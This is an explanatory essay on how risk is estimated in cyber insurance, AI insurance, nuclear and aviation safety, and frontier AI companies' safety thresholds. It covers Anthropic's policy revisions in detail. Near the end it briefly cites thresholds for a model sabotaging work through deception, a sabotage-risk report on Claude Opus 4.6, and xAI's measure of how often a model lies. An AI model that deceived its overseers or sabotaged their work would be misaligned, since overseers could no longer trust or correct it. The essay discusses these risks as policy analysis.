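Insurers also had little evidence for their base rates. In 56 of the filings, they explained to the state how they set their prices, and many admitted that they had no credible loss data. One took its frequencies from two surveys, including a 2011 survey of computer crime. Another used ten years of claims against people who manage other people's money, because that insurance had similar limits. A third insurer had received no claims in three years. Several studied their competitors' prices, which the researchers' slides describe as using another insurer's guess.

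Copying a competitor's price can be reasonable, because a price that has kept an insurer in business for years partly reflects actual losses. But if every insurer copies, they will all make the same mistake and won't notice it until the claims arrive.

The filings also leave out insurers in the "surplus lines" market, which don't have to file their formulas. These insurers now write nearly two-thirds of US cyber insurance by premium, so the public knows much less about how most of the market is priced.

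### The ransomware shock

Woods and Wolff (2024) divide the history of cyber insurance into an experimental stage, a data breach stage and a ransomware stage. When the ransomware stage began, insurers had some information about data breaches but much less about ransomware. Almost half of the older policies that Romanosky and colleagues read excluded extortion and ransom.

An insurer can lose a lot of money by underestimating how often attacks happen. If it keeps 35% of the hospital's $21,327 annual premium, it has about $13,900 a year for claims. With the attack costs estimated earlier and a $5 million limit, the average claim would be $2.6 million, so the premium would cover about one attack every 190 years. The hospital's own team expected one every ten years. If the team was right, the insurer would pay out about twelve times what it collected.

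Real insurers did not do nearly that badly, but Schwarcz and Wolff say that a huge rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise. The industry's loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, went above 50%. Insurers responded with large price increases, as figures from the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) show. (The NAIC is the association of US state insurance regulators.)

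| Year | Premiums from US insurers | Policies | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.3 billion | 3.3 million | $680 |
| 2020 | $2.8 billion | 4.0 million | $690 |
| 2021 | $4.8 billion | 3.7 million | $1,280 |
| 2022 | $7.2 billion | 3.9 million | $1,850 |
| 2023 | $7.2 billion | 4.4 million | $1,660 |
| 2024 | $7.1 billion | 4.4 million | $1,620 |

The averages are low because more than half of the policies are small additions to other business insurance. They also reflect changes in who bought cover and how much they bought. But the average premium nearly doubled in a year, and those changes probably could not have caused that unless insurers also raised prices steeply.

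Insurers also became stricter about security. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the insurers' Geneva Association, describes an airport that Allianz refused to cover, partly because staff could log in remotely without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The report also cites a 2024 Sophos survey in which 76% of companies with a policy had invested in their defences to qualify for it. Sophos sells such defences, and the survey doesn't show whether the investments prevented any attacks, but refusing cover probably influenced what companies bought.

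Cyber insurance rates then fell worldwide, and by 2025 they were 22% below their mid-2022 peak, according to figures from the broker Howden that the NAIC cites. Insurers had been making good profits, with claims and expenses together taking about 70% of premiums, and competition increased. The number of US claims meanwhile rose by almost 40% in 2024, to nearly 50,000.

The US cyber insurance loss ratio rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53.0% in 2025, its first year above 50% since the ransomware surge, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best (Mixides 2026, *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market*). Prices still fell in the first quarter of 2026, for the eighth quarter in a row, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). An AM Best analyst contrasted this with the ransomware surge, when insurers raised prices immediately.

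The 2025 figure may still get worse, because claims by third parties, such as customers who sue after a breach, are up 30% and take longer to settle. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that the average claim from large businesses nearly doubled at Chubb, the largest US cyber insurer.

The rating agencies AM Best and Fitch disagree about how much the US cyber insurance market grew in 2025. AM Best put premiums at $7.5 billion, up from $7.1 billion, and attributed most of the increase to policies insurers had moved to the US from offshore companies. Fitch reported growth of nearly 11% and attributed it to a surge in the number of policies, according to Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026). Both said prices had fallen.

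### Can insurers tell good risks from bad?

Schwarcz and Wolff say that most insurers price by revenue and industry because they can't assess a company's security well enough to base prices on it. A questionnaire might establish that a company uses multi-factor authentication but miss old accounts where nobody switched it on. Since better security doesn't lower the premium, companies learn that insurers don't much care about it.

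More than half of the formulas in the filings included security questions, which complicates this account. But an insurer can ask about security and give the answer little weight, so a better test is to compare the premiums companies paid with an independent measure of their security.

Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen did this with records from a large US insurance broker, in a study that Pain and Romanosky summarise. The independent measure was a score from firms that scan a company's systems from outside, looking for known flaws and signs of infection. These scores are imperfect but help predict incidents. Ning found that they made no meaningful difference to premiums. In 2021 and 2022, the years with the best data, applicants' own answers about their security significantly affected who got cover, but the scores didn't. Insurers limited their losses mainly by capping how much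 cover they sold, particularly to large companies.

The study covers one broker, and insurers were repricing their whole business at the time. Scoring firms also sometimes revise scores after an incident, which makes the scores look more useful than they were when the insurer had to decide. The result still agrees with Pain and Romanosky's conclusion that insurers struggle to distinguish precisely between customers. They wrote for the insurers' own association, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

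Some evidence suggests that better information is available. Pain and Romanosky cite a study by the broker Marsh which found that organisations that regularly tested their plans for responding to an attack were significantly less likely to make a breach-related claim. This is a correlation, and companies that rehearse probably also install software updates and make backups, so the rehearsals may explain only part of the difference. But if companies that rehearse make fewer claims, an insurer can safely charge them less, whatever the cause.

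Allianz found that customers' decisions significantly affected the size of the loss in over 80% of its large claims, and that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. This evidence is weaker because Allianz looked only at companies that had made a claim, and many companies without a claim may have had the same weaknesses.

Some insurers do reward security. At-Bay offers premium credits with its security packages, and customers who also buy its monitoring service pay a smaller share of the cost of a ransomware attack. At-Bay's loss ratio was about 56% in 2024, compared with 36% at Chubb. One year is too short to judge either company, since the ratios of the twenty largest insurers ranged from 9% to 96%.

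Insurers can tell good risks from bad to some extent. They refuse some of the worst applicants, and they could use outside scores more than they do. But they mostly don't adjust the price finely enough to make a company change its behaviour. Pain and Romanosky give the example of a customer who would save $10,000 on a policy by investing $100,000 in security, so the saving alone would take ten years to repay the investment.

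### The data that insurers don't combine

Insurers have far more data than they had in 2012. Romanosky proposed in 2022 that they combine the answers on insurance applications with later claims to find out which controls work. Insurers receive about 50,000 claims a year on about 4.4 million policies, a rate of roughly 1.1%. If a control reduced that rate to 0.9%, an insurer would need about 39,000 customers with the control and 39,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. The industry as a whole could easily supply that many customers, though it is a lot for one insurer.

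Legal worries have led insurers, customers and lawyers to help create the shortage of data in cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff note that insurers may avoid collecting details of an incident because people suing the customer could obtain them. According to Pain and Romanosky, the specialists who deal with an attack sometimes have reasons not to write a formal report.

### Why crude prices can be profitable

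Losing money made insurers correct their average price quickly, but it put much less pressure on them to price each customer correctly. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 careful customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year, and 1,000 careless ones, each with a 3% chance. It expects 40 claims totaling $40 million. To reach a loss ratio of 65%, it can charge everybody about $30,800, or it can charge the careful customers about $15,400 and the careless ones about $46,200. It expects the same profit either way.

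A competitor could undercut this price by charging careful customers $20,000. The first insurer would be left with customers who cost $30,000 each and pay $30,800. But the competitor would have to find out which customers were careful. If a proper technical assessment cost $20,000, each careful customer would cost $30,000 in total, and the competitor would lose money by charging $20,000. The crude price could therefore survive for years, even though everyone knew it was unfair to half the customers.

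The example leaves out companies that don't buy insurance. Ning found that riskier firms were more likely to buy it, so crude prices may attract riskier firms and drive away safer ones. Insurers can manage some of this by limiting cover and changing their prices every year.

Insurers estimate cyber risk and act on their estimates, so their practice gives little support to managers who dislike quantifying it. But insurers quantify only in as much detail as their business requires, and for most customers they don't need a separate estimate of the kind FAIR produces. A hospital deciding whether to buy a backup system needs a more detailed estimate than its insurer does, because the hospital can't average its losses over 2,000 other hospitals.

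### Losses that arrive together

Insurers can rely on averaging losses across customers only if those losses are mostly independent. A fire in Ohio doesn't start one in Texas, but companies in both states may use the same operating system and cloud provider, so a single failure can affect them all at once. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted computers around the world with no attacker involved.

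Insurers rely on catastrophe models for these events, which simulate many possible disasters and estimate the total loss from each. CyberCube's *Projecting Cyber Insurance Growth* says that insurers hold enough capital to survive an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 250. CyberCube, which sells such a model, put that capital at $20 billion in 2023, compared with about $8 billion in US premiums. If investors want a 10% return on it, the capital costs $2 billion a year, or a quarter of the premiums.

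Here an estimated probability directly affects how much cover insurers can sell and at what price. But insurers can hardly check the estimate against experience, and the same is true of the hospital's ransomware estimate. Even if the true chance were 1 in 100 a year, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such event in 25 years.

Insurers therefore don't rely on the models for every risk. A Munich Re executive interviewed in Banham's *Prickly Peril* did not believe anyone could yet model the largest systemic risks, and wanted insurers to exclude them. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, decided to exclude state-sponsored attacks. Many policies also exclude war and the failure of power or telephone networks.

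Participants in the 2012 workshop suggested that the federal government could share the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, made a similar proposal, arguing that insurers still couldn't price cyber risk accurately. A government guarantee might persuade insurers to sell more cover. It wouldn't make the probabilities easier to estimate, and it would pass some of the cost of a wrong estimate to the government.

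### New exclusions and policies for AI

AI companies and their customers often have some cover already, because older policies neither mention nor exclude AI. If a chatbot gives a client bad advice, the firm that used it might claim on its ordinary professional insurance. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and they had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, Lloyd's required its members to state in each property policy whether it covered cyber losses.

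Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. Verisk, which drafts standard insurance wording, wrote the exclusions. They are optional, so insurers can still cover AI. Some insurers, including W. R. Berkley, have filed their own exclusions.

Other insurers are selling policies specifically for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats with 26 insurance items: 14 AI policies, six older types of insurance and six sets of exclusions. Three people separately judged whether each item covered each threat, excluded it, left coverage unclear or had no public position on it.

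Insurers have been dividing AI risk by type of loss. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against a model performing worse than promised, for example because conditions have changed since its training data was collected. Armilla, which launched a policy with Lloyd's backing in 2025, emphasises liability for a model's false statements. Coalition covers some losses from deepfakes, which are faked recordings of real people.

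The study relied on public material and counted a threat as covered if an insurer's product page named it. Leung and colleagues therefore describe their count of covered threats as an upper limit. They don't show how many claims insurers would pay or how insurers set premiums.

They considered the most novel risk to be that thousands of companies depend on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. If one failed, all of those companies could make claims at once. An executive at the broker Aon thought insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many of them.

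CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers face a more basic problem: they can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such things.

### Will AI premiums reward safety?

Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers will price AI liability by a firm's size and industry, as they say insurers do for cyber risk. Records of harm from AI are few and go out of date quickly. Assessing a model's safety takes expertise that most insurers lack, and an insurer trying to win customers in a growing market won't want to spend heavily on it. Schwarcz and Wolff expect such premiums to keep insurers solvent without giving AI companies much reason to become safer, and they want regulators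 to require tests, audits and reports of harm instead. They repeated the argument a month later in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), after California passed an AI law that relied more on reporting than on liability.

They recognise that an AI model can also do harm by accident, and that accidents are often easier to predict than the attackers who cause most cyber losses and deliberately change their methods. However, they expect AI to change too fast for this to help insurers much outside a few narrow uses.

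Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, and suggests that insurers could have a similar effect on AI. This is a good argument against the claim that insurance does nothing for safety. It is consistent with the prediction about premiums, because an insurer can require a control and still charge everyone who has it the same price.

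A response to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI predicts that the way this market matures will profoundly affect AI safety. Its author points to start-ups that help insurers price AI risk, but also suggests that outside checks could become a box-ticking exercise. The author works for one of these start-ups, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated, and expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. They mistakenly value the US cyber insurance market at $16.5 billion, which is close to the worldwide total for 2025 in Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). Their general point still holds, since cyber insurance did become profitable. But insurers made it profitable with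 crude pricing, so its success is no evidence that they will reward safe AI companies.

Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about the ordinary businesses that use AI, which resemble the 2,000 customers in the example above. The largest AI developers could be different, because an insurer that collected $10 million a year from one could afford to spend $500,000 examining its models. But there are so few of these developers that they would produce too few claims to show whether the examinations predicted losses. The developers might also prefer to carry the risk themselves. AM Best says that many large companies have already moved some or all of their cyber risk to insurers they own.

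Daniel Carpenter has proposed that insurers estimate their losses for specific AI disaster scenarios, as they do for terrorism. An insurer can assume that a bomb of a certain size explodes at a certain address and add up what it would owe on every policy nearby, without knowing how likely the attack is.

The AI equivalent might be a three-day failure of a widely used model. Suppose 2,000 of an insurer's customers depend on the model and each would have a covered loss of $100,000. The insurer would owe $200 million. If it could afford only $150 million, it would have to insure 500 fewer of these customers or reduce their cover by a quarter. The insurer could make that decision now, after asking its customers which models they use.

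An insurer would still need a probability to set the price. If the failure had a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss would be $1,000 per customer, but at 1 in 1,000 it would be $100. Models of AI-enabled attacks may eventually narrow the range of probabilities for some kinds of harm. The scenarios can also miss the event that matters, as insurers' plans did with ransomware. But if insurers all used the same scenarios, a regulator could add up their estimated losses and see how much the industry would owe if one AI company's model failed.

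## Why nuclear regulators adopted probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers had the same problem as insurers trying to price a worldwide computer failure, because the accident they feared most had hardly ever happened. They eventually estimated its probability using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which maps the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and gives each step a probability. The steps are smaller failures, such as a pump that doesn't start, which are common enough to count. US regulators distrusted early versions of PRA and disowned part of the first full study. They did not adopt a general policy on using the method until twenty years after that study was published.

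### Early failures

In the 1950s and 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Under its deterministic approach, designers had to show that a plant could cope with each accident on a fixed list of "credible" accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe. They judged in general terms how likely these accidents were, but did not have to calculate the probabilities.

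*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes several failed attempts to estimate the probability of reactor accidents. In 1953, the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford site proposed calculating the chance of a disaster from the chain of small malfunctions that would cause it. Within eight months, the company found that it could not get realistic results, partly because its statisticians didn't know the reactors and its engineers didn't know statistics. When the Atomic Energy Commission asked experts for accident probabilities for a 1957 report, some refused because giving a number would suggest that the probability could be known.

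In 1965 a contractor estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion. At the lower figure, a reactor would average one accident every 700,000 or so times the age of the universe. The AEC did not believe the estimate and did not publish the report. It attributed much of the error to common-cause failures, in which a single problem disables several safeguards at once.

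### How event trees and fault trees work

Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years (the figures here are invented). It then needs at least one of its two diesel generators to run the cooling pumps. If neither starts, the crew has a few hours to restore power before the reactor core overheats.

An event tree starts with the loss of power and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one safeguard to its possible causes. In this example, each generator fails to start 1 time in 50, so independent failures would stop both 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the time. A shared cause, such as contaminated fuel or a repeated maintenance mistake, stops both 1 time in 1,000. The chance of losing both generators is therefore about 0.0004 + 0.001 = 0.0014. The crew fails to restore power in time 1 time in 10.

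| After outside power fails | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.05 × 0.9986 | 0.04993 |
| Neither starts, but the crew restores power in time | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.9 | 0.000063 |
| Neither starts and the crew is too late, so the core is damaged | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1 | 0.000007 |

This sequence would damage the core about 7 times per million years. If the analysts had left out common causes, they would have estimated 2 times per million years. They would also have concluded that adding a third identical generator made the accident fifty times rarer, when it would only reduce the frequency from 7 to about 5 times per million years.

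In a full analysis, the team repeats this for every sequence it can think of and adds up the results to get the plant's core damage frequency. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) calls this a level one PRA. Level two adds the chance that radioactive material escapes from the containment building, and level three adds the harm to people and property.

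### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

By the early 1970s, engineers had fault trees from the aerospace industry, and Congress was pressing the AEC for a proper estimate of reactor risk. The AEC recruited MIT professor Norman Rasmussen to lead a study of two reactors. The study took three years and cost $3 million, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Meanwhile, Congress abolished the AEC because its two roles conflicted, and the new NRC published the study in October 1975.

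Rasmussen's team concluded that serious accidents were more likely than experts had thought but usually less harmful. Small leaks of cooling water turned out to matter more than the large pipe breaks that designers had focused on. The public mostly heard about the executive summary, which compared reactors favourably with other dangers. The NRC's press release put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year.

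After Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In September 1978 the reviewers praised its use of event trees and fault trees but found its margins of error "greatly understated". They couldn't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. The study lacked data and had no good way to quantify failures with a common cause.

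On 18 January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress the Commission's response (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered its estimate of overall risk reliable. It still supported wider use of PRA. Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

This was a sensible distinction. If every frequency in a study is ten times too low, the total is also ten times too low, but the accidents are still ranked correctly. The ranking is wrong only when some estimates are much further off than others.

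Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators, misled by their instruments, shut down pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as major sources of risk, although it had not predicted this exact sequence or studied this make of reactor. Two official inquiries recommended that the NRC use PRA more.

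PRA also benefited from luck in the kind of accident that happened first. The Lewis group had criticised the study's treatment of fires and earthquakes. If one of those had caused the first meltdown at a large US plant, the study might have become an example of what PRA misses.

### Safety goals and plant studies

The NRC now needed to decide how safe a reactor should be. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces its answer to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts. The committee called for numerical goals in May 1979 and proposed a trial set in 1980, including a goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years. (One reactor running for one year is a reactor-year.)

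The NRC published trial safety goals in 1983 and final ones in August 1986. Under the final goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to people's other risks of death. For example, if other accidents killed 1 person in 2,000 each year, the yearly risk of death from reactor accidents should be at most 1 in 2 million. The NRC used the goals to judge general rules and told its staff not to use them for decisions about individual licences.

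In November 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent a letter asking every plant to search for its own weaknesses. The letter was formally a request and allowed other methods, but it strongly encouraged probabilistic risk assessment. Two years later the NRC published detailed studies of five plants, which estimated the chance of a core melt at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per plant per year.

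The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) finally made it general policy to use PRA more, as far as the methods and data allowed. The policy took effect on 16 August 1995, nine days before NIST withdrew FIPS 65. The NRC knew that its estimates were uncertain too, but said the uncertainty came from gaps in knowledge that PRA often exposed but did not create.

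### How a plant can use its estimate

Since July 1998, when the NRC published the first version of its PRA guide, owners have been able to use PRA to support a request to change a plant's design or operation. The current version, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), gives limits per reactor-year for core damage and for a large early release, which broadly means that a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away.

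| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1 million | Less than 1 in 10 million | Considers the change without requiring the plant's total |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release |
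| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in 1 million | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose the owner of the imaginary plant wants to service its generators less often, which would raise each one's chance of failing from 2% to 3%. If the chance of a common-cause failure stayed the same, the chance of losing both generators would rise from 0.0014 to 0.0019, and core damage from this sequence from 7 to 9.5 per million years. The increase of 2.5 per million years is in the middle row, so the owner would have to show that the whole plant's core damage frequency was below 1 in 10,000 per year.

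An owner who passes this test must also show that the plant would keep several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and then monitor the effects of the change. The NRC calls the limits "indicative" and examines a request more closely the nearer it comes to a limit. It allows only small increases in risk, partly because it doesn't fully trust the estimates. The older engineering rules therefore remain in force, and PRA helps the NRC decide where it can safely relax them or needs to add to them.

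The NRC requires PRA for newer plants with a combined construction and operating licence. Their owners must upgrade the analysis every four years until the plant closes permanently.

### Do the estimates match the accidents?

Commercial reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011, five cores have been damaged in that time, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. At the rates the NRC published in 1990, we would expect between 0.2 and 2.

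The comparison is a little unfair, since those rates were for five US plants and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. One tsunami also caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. Counting them as a single accident lowers the rate to one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, but Fukushima also shows that a per-reactor rate can hide a common cause that affects several reactors.

The US record can't settle the matter either. US plants have had no meltdown in roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. The chance of such a record would be about 64% if the true rate were one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years, and still about a third if it were one per 4,000. The NRC acknowledged in 1984 that it couldn't validate the totals directly. It put the uncertainty at about a factor of ten for failures inside the plant, and ten to thirty either way for outside causes such as earthquakes.

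Some early omissions were serious. In March 1975, seven months before Rasmussen's team published its study, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours. It affected more than 1,600 cables, including 628 that were important to safety, and operators had to make emergency repairs to shut the reactor down. The team added an estimate for such a fire in an appendix, but researchers didn't develop proper fire models until later. The team also missed a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed, as happened at Three Mile Island.

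The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000) that the calculations were still "overly optimistic". For example, they omitted used fuel stored in pools, and the NRC had set no minimum standard for plant owners' estimates. The group wanted the NRC to stop using PRA until analysts had fixed such problems.

The NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards rejected this in a letter, *Union of Concerned Scientists Report* (2000). It pointed out that conventional safety analysis had ignored human error and that PRA had drawn attention to it. Researchers who compared owners' estimates with the plants' actual performance found some too high and others too low, which is evidence against a consistent optimistic bias. Common-cause failures had also become significantly rarer, which the committee cited as an example of what engineers can achieve by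 concentrating on the largest risks.

But the committee conceded that human error was still one of the largest uncertainties, that many analyses covered only reactors at full power, and that some analyses were deficient. It also agreed that analysts should assess spent fuel pools and that the field needed quality standards. The committee's reply is strongest on individual failures, which engineers can count. It can't show that analysts have thought of every important accident sequence, although the committee considered a major omission unlikely after so many separate studies.

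### The aviation limit

Aircraft makers use the same tools to meet the much stricter US limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this limit to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

A manufacturer can't demonstrate this with test flights, because even 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers instead list the failures that could bring the aircraft down, then use fault trees and the failure rates of parts to show that each failure is rare enough. Regulators review this analysis before they certify the design. They also reject any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer thinks that failure is. The limit applies to each type of system failure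 and does not cover ordinary pilot error, so it is not a prediction of how often aircraft crash.

### What made the difference

Licensing power helped a great deal. A US reactor can't run without a licence, and since 1954 the law has required regulators to find that it adequately protects the public, so owners had good reason to comply when the NRC asked for plant studies. OMB, by contrast, could tell agencies to analyse their computer risks but supervised them loosely. Licensing power was not enough on its own, though, since the AEC had it for twenty years and made little use of probabilities.

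Component data made the estimates credible. If a hundred plants each tested two generators once a month, they would record 2,400 starts a year and, at the rate assumed above, about 48 failures. Such data are a weaker guide to attacks, because attackers look for a new way to cause a failure after an engineer fixes the old one. The advisory committee recognised this limit in 1980, when it listed sabotage among the reasons nobody could confidently show that fuel melts were much rarer than its goal. PRA also fits AI systems poorly because it typically relies on failure data and well-understood behaviour, as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out.

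The industry was also small and fairly uniform. The US had about a hundred reactors, nearly all of two basic types, so experts could study a few in depth and apply much of what they learned to the rest. They still had to analyse each plant separately, because even "sister" plants differed in equipment and procedures. The advisory committee admitted that results depended partly on which team did the work.

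The accident probably sped up adoption more than anything else, but it may not have been essential, since the Commission already supported wider use of PRA in January 1979. It is hard to know how much that support would have achieved without the accident. Wellock quotes a senior NRC official who said that the Commission's criticism of the study had "a chilling effect on the staff". The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* warns that PRA's later success has made its history look inevitable.

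Cost savings became important later. By the 1990s the NRC was using PRA to find rules that cost plants money without making them much safer, and its 1995 policy aimed partly to reduce such burdens. Of the 17 organisations that commented on the draft policy, 12 explicitly supported more use of PRA and none opposed the policy. Six of the 17 were electricity companies. The prospect of savings gave plant owners a reason to keep their estimates good enough for a regulator to accept, though it can't explain why the NRC revived PRA after 1979.

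Security managers seldom have that incentive. Under the payment-card rules, for example, a better estimate of whether anyone will exploit a flaw saves a shop nothing unless the shop can get an exception.

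## The thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

A US nuclear plant owner who wants to use PRA to relax a safety rule must show the NRC how much the change would add to the yearly chance of core damage. AI companies set their own limits and judge for themselves whether a model has reached one. None of the limits in this table is a probability of harm.

| Company and version | What triggers action | Number | What the number measures | Who decides |
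|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, commit sabotage or automate research | Cost within a factor of 5; double the rate of progress | Price of replacing researchers; speed of AI development | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "High" or "Critical" capability | One-fifth of the time a new generation of models took in 2024 | Speed of AI development | Company leaders, with advice from a safety group and oversight by a board committee |
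| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A "critical capability level" | None | – | Google's internal safety councils |
| Meta, February 2025 | Ability to enable or assist a catastrophic scenario | None | – | Senior managers |
| xAI, August 2025 | Results on two kinds of test | Below 1 in 20; below 1 in 2 | How often a model answers forbidden questions; how often it lies | The company, which assigns an owner to each risk |

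The policies also resemble one another. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, lists commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready, and to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate their capabilities.

### Anthropic's first limits

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the safeguards were supposed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place before its models reached the next ASL. It never expressed the acceptable level of risk as a probability.

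The 2023 policy did have numbers for testing. Anthropic had to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) between a tested model and the danger level. With that buffer, a successor trained with several times as much effective compute would still be below the danger level.

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework, it found that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not support confident predictions about it. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. In October 2024 it replaced the buffer figure with a general requirement to estimate informally how further training would affect a model. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because its best tests changed too often, and began to require an "affirmative case" that a model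 was far enough from each threshold.

The thresholds still influenced what Anthropic did. In May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons. But ruling out dangerous capabilities became harder with each model. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and admitted that such decisions required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

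### The rewrite of February 2026

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would keep what had worked, fix the shortcomings and make its decisions more transparent. The most important change was to the promise to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI develops, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

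The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations alone. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also commits to a delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs. Anthropic would need to know a lot about other companies' unreleased work to establish either condition, so neither is likely to apply often. It can still pause for other reasons.

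Critics saw this as a retreat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports an exchange in October between the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin listed the loss of the unilateral commitment among several reasons to doubt the company. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, such as strict filters on biological questions. Those decisions are evidence of the company's intentions, but an outsider can't infer from them how much risk would make it stop.

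The old promise to pause may also have offered less protection than it seemed to, because a company that can't measure how close a model is to a threshold can keep the promise and still pause too late.

### What version 3.4 requires

The current policy has four capability thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least as bad as those of covid-19;
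- having enough access, autonomy and skill at deception that sabotage by the model could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams, with AI research as the test case for now.

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It instead recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" for safety. For the weapons thresholds, for example, the developer should argue that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model.

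This is close to a risk threshold, because it concerns the likelihood of harm, but "significantly" has no numerical value. In the earlier example of twenty groups trying to make a weapon, a model raised the yearly chance of a success from about 2% to about 4%. Readers could call that increase significant because the chance doubled, or small because it rose by only two percentage points. Anthropic recognises that people will disagree about what counts as a good assessment, and thinks the best solution would be for third parties to judge the arguments of all the leading developers.

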